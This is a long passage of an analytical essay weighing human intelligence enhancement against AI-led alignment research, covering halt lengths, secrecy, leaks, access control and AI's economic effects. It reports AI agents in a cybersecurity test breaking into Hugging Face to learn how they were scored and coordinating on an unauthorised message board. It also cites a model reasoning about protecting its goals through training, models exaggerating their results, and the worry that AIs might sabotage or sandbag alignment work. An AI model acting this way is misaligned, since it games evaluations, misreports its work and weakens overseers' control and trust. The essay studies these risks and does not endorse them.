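The methods that would require the shortest halts are also the least likely to work. kman, who co-wrote a well-known proposal for editing adult brains, now considers it "very overly optimistic" and thinks it would need major breakthroughs. He still wants to pursue adult enhancement, but thinks it is much harder than changing embryos, which he considers quite likely to succeed within a couple of decades. He wrote this in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

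Narrow AI could shorten the research. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow AI that specialises in medicine, and in 2023 Yudkowsky suggested an exemption for systems that work only on biology and haven't learned from internet text. If such tools halved the research time, the halt would need to last 41–66 years instead of 46–76 for edited embryos, and about 18–48 years instead of 26–63 for adult gene editing. The saving is proportionally larger for adults because the embryo route also includes the years children take to grow up, which AI can't shorten.

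A halt this long has to survive many changes of government. If it has the same chance of failing every year, the chance that it lasts is:

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 61% | 49% |
| 2% | 55% | 36% | 24% |
| 5% | 21% | 8% | 3% |

Past treaties suggest that a yearly failure rate of 1 per cent would be hard to achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades and expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A treaty with an even chance of lasting 35 years has a yearly failure rate of about 2 per cent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more hopeful precedent. It has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it and built a bomb.

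The halt would also get harder to enforce. In his Time article, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the cap on computing power over the years to compensate for more efficient training. Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI halves every two years. After 40 years the cap would have to be about a million times lower, at 10²⁰. A single graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second can reach that in twelve days, so governments would have to restrict desktop computers that anyone might own. To avoid this, they would have to restrict research on training methods.

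A commenter on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum warns that if chipmakers kept improving their chips during a long halt, AI would advance much faster once the halt ended, perhaps leaving the world worse off than if there had been no halt. The commenter would cut the capacity to make chips and ban research into more efficient ones. Another participant proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. He estimated that anyone who broke the halt would then need 10 to 20 years to catch up with where AI had been, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement.

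Even if the halt holds, many people may die whom an aligned superintelligence could have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 3 billion in 50 years. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the same people. They want faster medical research in the meantime, and they suggest preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them, though nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain. Their reply is convincing if a rushed superintelligence is very likely to be misaligned, but someone who thinks it would probably turn out well has a much stronger reason to object to the delay.

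The plan therefore can't run alongside AI development. According to the proposal, enhanced researchers couldn't win a race to align superintelligence six years from now, and most of the forecasts in the previous section leave them no more time than that. Even adults enhanced with the help of near-future AI would probably need more time than an arms race would allow.

### Whether enhanced people have safer motives

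Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs aren't. An enhanced researcher would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as other people, and the cleverest people alive already share everyone else's basic social motives. The claim applies only to modest enhancement. The researchers would need only enough ability to design a superintelligence properly. They wouldn't have to become superintelligent themselves and keep their minds intact through the change.

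AI developers have no such starting point, and two reports add to the evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined a July attack in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

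Neither case involved an AI that wanted to hurt people, and a student might also break the rules to find out how a test works, for example by stealing a marking scheme. But a fault can spread more widely among AI agents. If 1,200 students sat an exam, a few might plan a burglary, and some of the others would probably report them. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its faults, so they are less likely to restrain one another.

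People vary more than AIs do, which helps in a group but makes each individual less predictable. If one gifted person in a hundred would seize power given the chance, a team of 500 would include about five such people, and the other 495 would have to stop them. Every dictator has had human motives, and enhancement could make an ambitious person more dangerous even if it didn't increase their ambition.

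Enhancement could also change people's values. Yudkowsky himself has warned that selecting people for unusual niceness would change other traits too and affect their psychology in strange ways. One of the scenario's authors imagined brain implants that tended to drive people slightly insane. While scientists worked on a safer version, a million people might already be using the unsafe one and trying to build superintelligence in their basements.

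The same author worried that enhanced people might race to build AI, and do it faster because they were cleverer. He pointed out that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have very high IQs. His opponent in the debate replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced. A halt would help by making racing illegal. But inspectors of ordinary ability would have to catch lawbreakers much cleverer than themselves, and this would get harder the more successful the enhancement was.

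Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fearing a power grab is reasonable. They think the danger is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

These conditions are much easier to meet with adults than with embryos. An institution could choose a forty-year-old who had spent her career helping others, enhance her a little, and continue only if her colleagues still recognised her character. An embryo has no character to assess, so the institution would have to wait and choose among edited people as adults. Those it rejected would keep their abilities and could use them elsewhere.

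Slow enhancement also causes long delays when each step takes a generation. If the first edited generation had to grow up and prove trustworthy before anyone created a smarter one, the wait for researchers would rise from 36–46 years to 62–72. The most feasible method therefore fits the proposal's safeguards worst.

The proposal doesn't describe the institution in any detail. The institution could at least separate the power to design a superintelligence from the power to build one, so that enhanced researchers would have to persuade people outside their group. But a sufficiently clever and dishonest team might persuade those people of anything. The best protection would probably be several enhanced teams with different backgrounds, each with a strong reason to find faults in the others' designs.

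On balance, the claim that enhanced people would be *safer* than an AI trained by today's methods is well supported for modest gains in adults whose characters are already known. The support weakens as the enhancement grows, because there is less human experience to judge by.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. OpenAI made an early attempt at this in 2023, when it committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence within four years, largely by building AI that could do such research. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the commitment but doubted that the plan made the hard parts easier. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had left.

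Carlsmith makes a more careful case. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this standard, so reaching it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. Developers who built such an AI could run many copies and finish the remaining research far faster than people could. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge how hard alignment is by whether people could solve it alone.

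*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, proposes something similar. Developers would create AI agents comparable to emulations of the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then have them solve the rest of the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They add that nobody has a set of correct solutions to train it on, or a reliable way to check its proposals. In the earlier example, if AIs produced 2,000 proposals of which 100 would work, and human reviewers still accepted a fifth of the unsound ones, an accepted proposal would have the same 19 per cent chance of working as before.

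In reply, Carlsmith separates research that people can test from research they can only think about. A method for detecting deception, for example, can be tried on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. Scientists have a good record of judging testable research. He wants AIs to do a huge amount of it first and use the results to find better ways of checking the more philosophical research. In the earlier example, the AIs would start by lowering *f*.

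This is a good answer as long as the AIs are trying to help. Carlsmith worries that they might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly, and that developers might not spend enough time or money on it. In Epoch's 2026 tests, the models exaggerated their results and preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution.

He also asks advocates of enhancement why enhanced people would succeed if no amount of AI research at the level of top human experts would be enough. Their best answer is that the enhanced researchers would be above that level and would want to get it right. They couldn't compete on quantity, though. In a scenario from Astral Codex Ten, AIs put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment, whereas 1,000 enhanced people working for 20 years would supply 20,000, about a million times less. That gives AI an overwhelming advantage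 if alignment mostly takes a great deal of testable work, but the extra quantity may be worth little if the main requirement is the judgement to reject a convincing mistake.

Carlsmith supports ethical and cautious work on enhancement, and he concedes that it might be preferable to AI research if AI were halted for an extremely long time. But he doesn't think anyone should count on such a halt. The disagreement is therefore partly about politics, since someone who thinks governments could stop AI for 60 years has much more reason to choose enhancement than someone who thinks they could stop it for only five.

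### Augmentation in Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for slowing AI down relies on AI research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In the scenario, the two countries set a joint limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AIs are about as clever as the greatest human geniuses. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AIs and human monitors watch them for sabotage. Around 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them control of things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. In their introduction to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still roughly double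 every year during the slowdown.

Enhanced people have no part in this. They are also missing from Plan S, a shorter alternative scenario in which the world stops AI for decades, although enhancement would seem to fit best there. When a reader asked why, one author answered that he considered enhancement less important than others did. He thought the world could prepare for superintelligence in other ways, such as better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and rules that make developers prove their systems safe. He also admitted that he was somewhat reluctant to raise a topic that would anger many readers.

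The reader replied that enhancement is what people should do with the extra time. The reader argued that nobody should make an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity at its present level of intelligence is in a similar state. The reader also thought alignment might be further beyond today's researchers than a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. If so, a decade of better rules and lie detectors wouldn't be nearly enough.

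The two then found that they had been discussing different plans. The reader wanted to raise the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points. The author said that this would take at least 40 years, because most people wouldn't accept the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up, and that even 60 years would probably be too few. This is a strong objection to enhancing everyone, but it hardly affects the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, who need only enough enhanced people for a research programme. The author's fear of a race among the enhanced still applies to their plan.

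Augmentation does appear as a fallback in one of the scenario's technical supplements, which is about a responsible company that leads its rivals by a year at most. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises this supplement. If aligning AI looks too hard, the company could use AIs that are still under control to develop whole-brain emulation, so that human minds could work at AI speed. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists, and it might cost trillions of dollars. The roadmap calls the idea almost hopeless for a single company with so short a lead, and briefly mentions biological enhancement of adults as an even more speculative option.

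An emulation programme of this kind would need a much shorter halt than Yudkowsky and Soares want, but at a more difficult moment. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers who reach human-level AI would be certain to lose profit if they stopped but would only risk disaster if they went on, and that this would bias their judgement towards going on. Stopping now avoids that temptation but gives up the AI labour that might make emulation possible within a few years.

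## How much secrecy each route needs and allows

A halt to AI development works only if governments can detect violations, and a head start for safety researchers lasts only if rivals can't copy their work. Both depend on what people can hide. But a project can be easy to hide and still be more dangerous when hidden. Embryo editing would be fairly easy to conceal, but concealment would make harmful side effects harder to find.

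### Enhancement for safety researchers only

The best reason to keep enhancement secret, which Muehlhauser included in his 2013 list of considerations, is that if alignment researchers found a way to raise their own intelligence and shared it with nobody else, they would speed up alignment without speeding up the work of building AI. No other use of enhancement would speed up alignment as much relative to that work.

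He thought, with good reason, that this looked "awfully hard". Alignment researchers would need biologists, surgeons or fertility doctors to develop the method, and few of them would have any special loyalty to alignment. They would also need volunteers to test it on. If it worked, other scientists would notice that a dozen people in one small field had suddenly become far more productive, and would look for the cause.

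One of his readers thought that even attempting secrecy would be a mistake. The reader argued that secrecy is too easily undone, and that maintaining it takes constant effort, distracts people from the project and often drives them away. It also gives the project's leaders more power, because they decide who may know what, and in this case they would also decide who could become cleverer.

Muehlhauser saw one possible exception, a technique that greatly raised intelligence but carried, say, a 10 per cent chance of cancer. A few people devoted to alignment might use it anyway, while AI researchers in general might not. The technique could be public, because only people willing to take that risk would use it.

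This sorting would have to be very strong, since far more people build AI than try to align it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of 100 alignment researchers and 1 per cent of 10,000 AI developers accept a roughly 10 per cent risk of cancer. That would produce 20 enhanced researchers and 100 enhanced developers. For the numbers to be equal, the researchers would have to be 100 times as willing as the developers. It isn't obvious that they would be more willing at all, because a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone and a developer who expects AI to cure cancer both have little reason to worry about getting cancer in twenty years.

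Another reader suggested that MIRI could pay for its employees to use genetic enhancement when it became available, so that people who cared about alignment would be early users and could raise their children to care about it too. This plan needs no secrecy either, but it would produce few enhanced people, and the children might prefer other careers.

In 2012, members of an online forum imagined the morning someone switches on an aligned superintelligence and listed what might have gone right beforehand. In the best version, only the safety team has access to intelligence amplification, and it works at a high-security site, perhaps offshore. In a less favourable version, others can get the technology too, but the team and its supporters adopt it more. In the version they considered just good enough, everybody has it, and the team merely keeps up with competitors who use it to build AI. They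 therefore treated exclusive access as an advantage but not a requirement. One reader found the best version alarming and asked whether a new AI ought to begin by wiping out a group that had kept the most effective enhancements from everyone else.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* considers restricting access largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so the public would have a strong claim to a more powerful version. The essay doesn't insist that inventors share a method immediately, but it warns that keeping one secret could speed up the AI development that enhancement is meant to make safer. A government might pursue AI more urgently if a rival country was enhancing its own people and not sharing the technology.

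Secrecy would also make the enhancement itself more dangerous. Suppose an implant damages the judgement of one patient in 200. A secret programme with 30 patients would have only a 14 per cent chance of including at least one such case before it expanded, compared with 99 per cent for an open programme with 1,000 patients.

### Why AI developers keep secrets

A trained AI is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who steals the file can run the AI without its developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards by training it a little more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares protecting the weights of dangerous models to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. It also aims to stop criminals from misusing a model through its ordinary interface, which requires good safeguards as well as secrecy. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI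 Futures Project, predicted that spies would steal both weights and the methods used to produce them.

Methods are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways an insight might leak. An employee can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A laboratory can reduce the risk by dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. To resist the most capable states, it might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

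File size explains part of the difference. Under Plan A, research data centres would send out no more than about a megabyte of data a second. At that rate, smuggling out a 10-terabyte model would take nearly four months, even using the whole connection, while a page describing a better way to train the model would take a few thousandths of a second.

Some results are awkward because they help with both safety and capability. In the 2011 discussion of Wei Dai's argument, one participant suggested that alignment researchers might stick to subjects such as metaethics, which wouldn't help anyone build an unaligned AI. Work on reasoning under logical uncertainty would help with both aligned and unaligned AI. Researchers could do that work in secret, but the participant doubted that they could keep secrets well enough. The problem has become more common since then, because a technique that makes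 a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

Companies keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors, and a company close to superintelligence might also do so for fear that its government would shut it down or take it over. These motives can be hard to tell apart from concern about safety, since all of them lead to the same secrecy.

### Too few people checking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that training the most powerful AIs in secret would be unsafe because too few people would be checking the work. There is no reliable test for alignment, so safety depends heavily on somebody noticing a mistake. In a secret project, only a small group could notice one, and they would probably be in a hurry and have a financial stake in what they found.

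Every extra person who can find a mistake can also leak the secret. Suppose, using invented figures, that people act independently and that each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year and a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular serious flaw.

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts a year | Chance that someone notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 23% |
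| 20 | 82% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | under 1% | nearly 100% |

Colleagues in one company tend to share assumptions, so the real chance of noticing is probably lower than the table shows, and adding an outsider raises it more than adding another insider.

Standalone AI makes small secret projects more practical. If agents can do the work of 480 researchers, a team of 500 can shrink to 20. Managers can record everything the agents write and erase what the agents have learned, and agents don't change jobs or talk to journalists. The smaller team also has hundreds fewer people who might object. If one of the remaining 20 spoke out, many people might dismiss the warning as hype because AI companies have so often boasted about their models.

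Outside evaluators can replace some of the missing people. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A METR evaluator describes the restrictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by showing how it related to misalignment, so it couldn't ask the open-ended questions that might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. During a separate test, only one METR employee knew what was going on, and he had to hide it from his manager for three weeks.

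Once a wider group could discuss the findings, its members raised many considerations the small group had missed. This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, although the person reporting it would have an easier job with more access.

Plan A would go much further. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher sees, including training code and experimental results, and could pay to run their own experiments. The METR evaluator would welcome this but admits it would destroy some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. It might also discourage companies from testing for bad behaviour, because they couldn't hide an embarrassing result.

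The AI Futures Project has roughly estimated how much progress in AI methods would leak under three sets of rules.

| Rules | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| The public can see nearly all research | 67% |
| Inspectors publish edited reports, and researchers can come and go | 47% |
| Researchers stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

If these guesses are about right, moving from edited reports to full openness gives away another fifth of the progress but lets anyone in the world check the work. That looks worthwhile if the main danger is a mistake by the leading developers, but not if it is a hidden rival.

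Even full research transparency does not include releasing a model's weights. Withholding them does little harm to safety, since outsiders can test a model thoroughly without a copy of them. The main disagreement is over how much developers should disclose about their methods.

### Restricted release in 2026

A company can choose a middle course between secrecy and publication by letting selected people use a model that stays on servers the company controls. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws. At first it gave only a handful of organisations access because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

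The company still divides its models this way. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, released together in November, are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory, organisations must apply for Mythos, and those that do only general software or office work can't get it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why users are separated by occupation. The skill that lets a security team find and repair a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it, so the public models block most cybersecurity work and vetted professionals get fewer restrictions. Official bodies can qualify too, and The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported one case in September.

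This resembles the best of the 2012 scenarios, with computer security in place of alignment. Defenders get the added capability first, and its existence doesn't have to be kept secret. This is possible because users never receive the weights, so Anthropic can vet applicants and later revoke their access. Access to Mythos has stopped and started. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported in June that the company was restoring it for selected organisations after the government agreed.

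Biological enhancement offers no such control. A clinic could vet parents, but it couldn't undo their child's genetic changes twenty years later if she decided to build unaligned AI. A manufacturer might be able to switch off an implant remotely, but few people would want a company to have that power over their thinking.

Laboratories also have internal models that they don't offer to customers. Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to restrict a powerful aid to thinking to one group, but a company that reserves its best model for its own staff has largely done so. Most of those staff build AI, though, so the secrecy may speed up AI development, which is the wrong work to speed up.

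Laws now require companies to disclose some of what they know about these risks. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The public doesn't see those summaries.

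In the European Union, once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that a model trained at this scale could pose risks to society as a whole, so the developer must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The rules are mainly for models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that never leaves the laboratory.

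Neither law requires a company to publish weights or training methods. Regulators can therefore learn about a danger without exposing much that is worth stealing, but they have to rely heavily on the company's own account of it.

### What outsiders can see

A large AI project is hard to hide. The biggest AI supercomputer of early 2025, xAI's Colossus, used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 homes. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites would easily spot a government project to build superintelligence, and that rivals could sabotage it. Putting the computers deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

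However, a satellite can't show whether a data centre's computers are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. Secrecy can therefore make even an innocent project less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government unable to tell the difference might attack a harmless data centre, so they want rival states to allow inspections.

Chips are easier to hide than data centres. In the Plan A scenario, governments find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips by inspecting large data centres and tracing the rest through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.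 That is about a third of China's computing power, and sales records for those chips are presumably false or missing.

The smuggling estimate doesn't refute the scenario, because many of the smuggled chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find. The scenario also allows for a secret project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of some 200 million worldwide by 2029. But if all the chips in Epoch's median estimate went to one hidden project, that project would already be larger than the scenario assumes.

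Theoretical research is even harder to detect, because people can do it on ordinary computers and in conversation. *HIA and X-risk part 2* predicts that enhanced people would be especially good at this research, so successful enhancement would make a ban on AI harder to enforce.

Enhancement needs far less equipment than standalone AI. A fertility clinic that edited embryos would look like any other from the street, and a hospital could implant devices in fifty people without using noticeably more electricity. He Jiankui kept his embryo-editing experiment from the public until after the twins were born, even though several foreign scientists knew about it. It came to light in November 2018, when a journalist found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials.

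Larger programmes would be easier to discover. Clinics producing 1,000 edited children a year would involve about 2,000 parents, and at least one would probably talk. Testing the children's DNA would also reveal the programme, since each child would have far more favourable variants than chance could explain. A brain scan would reveal an implant.

These differences suggest that governments could stop large AI projects more reliably than small enhancement programmes. A treaty that halted AI and allowed enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would be easier to police than one that did the reverse, though this advantage would shrink as training got cheaper. Inspectors would also have more time to find a hidden embryo programme, because its first children could not do research for more than twenty years, while a hidden AI project might produce something dangerous within months.

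### What a thief gains

The damage from a leak depends mostly on how soon the thief can use what leaked. The table assumes that the stolen technology already works, and uses the earlier estimates of how long each method takes to deploy.

| What leaks | What the thief still needs | Time until it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trained AI | Chips to run it | Days |
| A whole-brain emulation | Chips to run it | Days |
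| A better way to train AI | Chips, data and a training run | Months |
| A method for editing adult brains | A laboratory, doctors and patients | 1–3 years |
| The design of an implant that improves thinking | A factory, surgeons and patients | 5–10 years, less without safety trials |
| A method for editing embryos | A clinic, parents and a generation of children | About 26 years |

Suppose one country begins editing embryos in 2040 and a rival steals the method in 2050. The first country's enhanced researchers start work in 2065. The rival needs a year to set up its clinics and then has to wait for the edited children to grow up, so even with perfect knowledge of the method, its researchers start in 2076, 11 years later. But if an AI company is two years ahead and a rival steals its weights, the rival has an equally capable AI within days. The company's only remaining advantage is that it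 better understands how to build the next one.

Secrecy therefore has to be much tighter for AI, but it may not have to last as long. A company racing to superintelligence might need to protect its weights for a year or two. A country that wanted to keep rivals from starting to edit embryos until its own first edited children had grown up would have to protect the method for 25 years. With a 5 per cent chance of a leak each year, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of keeping the secret that long. But a leak in the twentieth year would do it little harm, since it would still be about twenty years ahead.

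Unlike other forms of augmentation, emulation would need secrecy as tight as AI does, for as long as the emulation's file existed. A thief who copied an emulated alignment researcher would get her knowledge of the project as well as her abilities. He could also make many copies of her and alter them until one was willing to work for him.

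## Who gets the added capability

A technology that raises intelligence will spread as people buy it, get it from a government or work for someone who owns it. It can also spread through theft, but less often. The table compares who ends up with the added capability on each route and who could take it away.

| Route | Who has the ability | What limits its spread | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
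| Embryo selection or editing | The child | Clinics, and parents willing to use IVF | Nobody |
| Brain implants | The patient | Surgeons, and the risk of an operation | The manufacturer, if it can switch the device off |
| AI tools | The user | Price and internet access | The company that runs the model |
| Whole-brain emulation | Whoever runs the file | Computing power | Whoever owns the computers |
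| Standalone AI | Whoever directs the system | Computing power | Whoever owns the computers |

Genetic enhancement is the only route on which the added ability belongs entirely to the enhanced person. Rich families might get it first, but no clinic or government could later transfer the ability to somebody else. At the other extreme, standalone AI could give one firm or state all the added capability while everyone else's abilities stayed the same.

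### How a technology changes the value of work

Economists call a technology a complement if it makes people's work more valuable, and a substitute if it replaces that work. Suppose a translator does two pages an hour at $20 a page, earning $40 an hour. A program that suggests phrases lets her do four pages an hour. Even if competition cuts the price to $15 a page, she now earns $60 an hour. But if an AI can translate equally well by itself for $1 a page, no customer will pay her more than that, and at four pages an hour she earns at most $4. Customers keep part of the money that used to go to translators, because prices are lower, and the AI's owner gets the rest.

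She loses bargaining power as well as income, because a publisher that can use the AI instead doesn't have to listen when she asks for better conditions. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that losing bargaining power is the greater danger. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth with everyone, but people whose work was no longer needed would have little power to stop the owners from changing the arrangement later. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

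So far, technology has mostly complemented workers. Brynjolfsson notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, because an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. He also thinks power has stayed fairly dispersed because useful knowledge was in people's heads. Nobody can know everything needed to run an industry, and nobody can legally buy an engineer's knowledge away from her. But a company can buy, copy and concentrate knowledge once it is in software. By this reasoning, genetic enhancement would leave bargaining power with the enhanced people, while standalone AI would move it to the AI's owners.

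Brynjolfsson thinks the market too strongly favours machines that replace workers. Matching a human skill is a convenient goal for researchers because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace one worker with one machine without redesigning the business. Neither group bears the harm that job losses do to a town.

He adds that complementing workers creates more value in the long run than replacing them. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and free chariot repairs, but no modern medicine. This argument is weaker than it was in 2022 because it depends on machines only repeating existing work, and an AI that can prove new theorems might also invent new medicines.

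### When one worker's loss is another's gain

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023) that the same technology can replace one worker and help another. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, one that only skilled workers can do well and one that anyone can do.

Here is an example with invented figures that fit the model. At first, 100 skilled workers each earn $100 a day and 200 other people each earn $60 a day elsewhere. An AI then takes over the skilled task, and anyone can produce output worth $84 a day, after subtracting the cost of the AI and some efficiency lost by splitting the job. If employers compete for workers until wages reach that level, the skilled workers each lose $16 a day and the others each gain $24. Total pay rises from $22,000 to $25,200 a day and is shared more equally.

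London taxi drivers typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets, and then free navigation apps made that skill nearly worthless. Drivers' wages fell, but people who had never memorised the streets could now do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

Brynjolfsson co-wrote a study of a call centre where an AI suggested replies to the staff. Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average and by about a third among beginners, but the best agents hardly gained. The AI had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it augmented the beginners by copying knowledge that had made those agents hard to replace. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite this case.

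The objection shows that it is a mistake to judge a technology only by whether it automates a task. But the benefits depend on a second task still needing people. Uber drivers gained from automated navigation because somebody still had to drive, and a self-driving car removes that need too. Standalone AI, by definition, completes the work without a person. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that if machines did every economically valuable task better than people, workers would very plausibly become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI, whether or not unemployment rose.

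As long as some people's work is still valuable, taxes could compensate those who lose income to AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the wages of workers it complements and cuts the wages of workers it can replace. The tax rate needed to compensate the second group first rises and then falls. Suppose 100 people each earn $100 a day until AI raises the wages of 60 of them to $130 and cuts the others' to $80. A tax of about 10 per cent on the winners restores the losers' pay to $100. If the winners later earn $300 and the losers $60, a tax of about 9 per cent is enough, because the winners' incomes have grown faster than the losers' shortfall.

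The money is therefore available, at least in the model. Whether governments would collect and distribute it depends on politics, which AI could also change.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies a similar argument to governments. States build schools and roads partly because educated people with good jobs pay more tax. A state that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to do so. Political scientists call the poor results in many such countries the resource curse, and Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If a government came to get most of its revenue from AI companies, educating its citizens would no longer pay for itself.

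They also expect inherited wealth to matter more. An investor with a billion dollars still has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge and often care about something other than money. This gives a clever person with no money a way to rise. That way up may close once an investor can rent a thousand copies of a brilliant AI researcher.

The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, though the country was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Results vary even among dictatorships with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

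The analogy depends on the evidence about oil, which is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on resources did not go with more authoritarian government. In many of the tests, resources even seemed to make governments less authoritarian. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Since about 1980, countries without much oil have become democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The likely reason is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s.

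Andersen and Ross's reply supports a narrower version of the resource curse, in which oil helps dictatorships survive but doesn't necessarily turn democracies into dictatorships. This gives more reason to worry about AI revenue strengthening existing autocrats than about its effect on the United States. Most AI revenue now goes to companies, as most oil revenue did before the 1970s. A government's incentives might change only once it taxed or owned much of the industry, and until then the companies would gain the power.

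In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that economic incentives act slowly, and that if people lost control for any reason other than misaligned AI, the cause would more likely be a coup or AI propaganda. The reply was that coups become much easier once people have lost their economic role.

### Rulers who no longer need helpers

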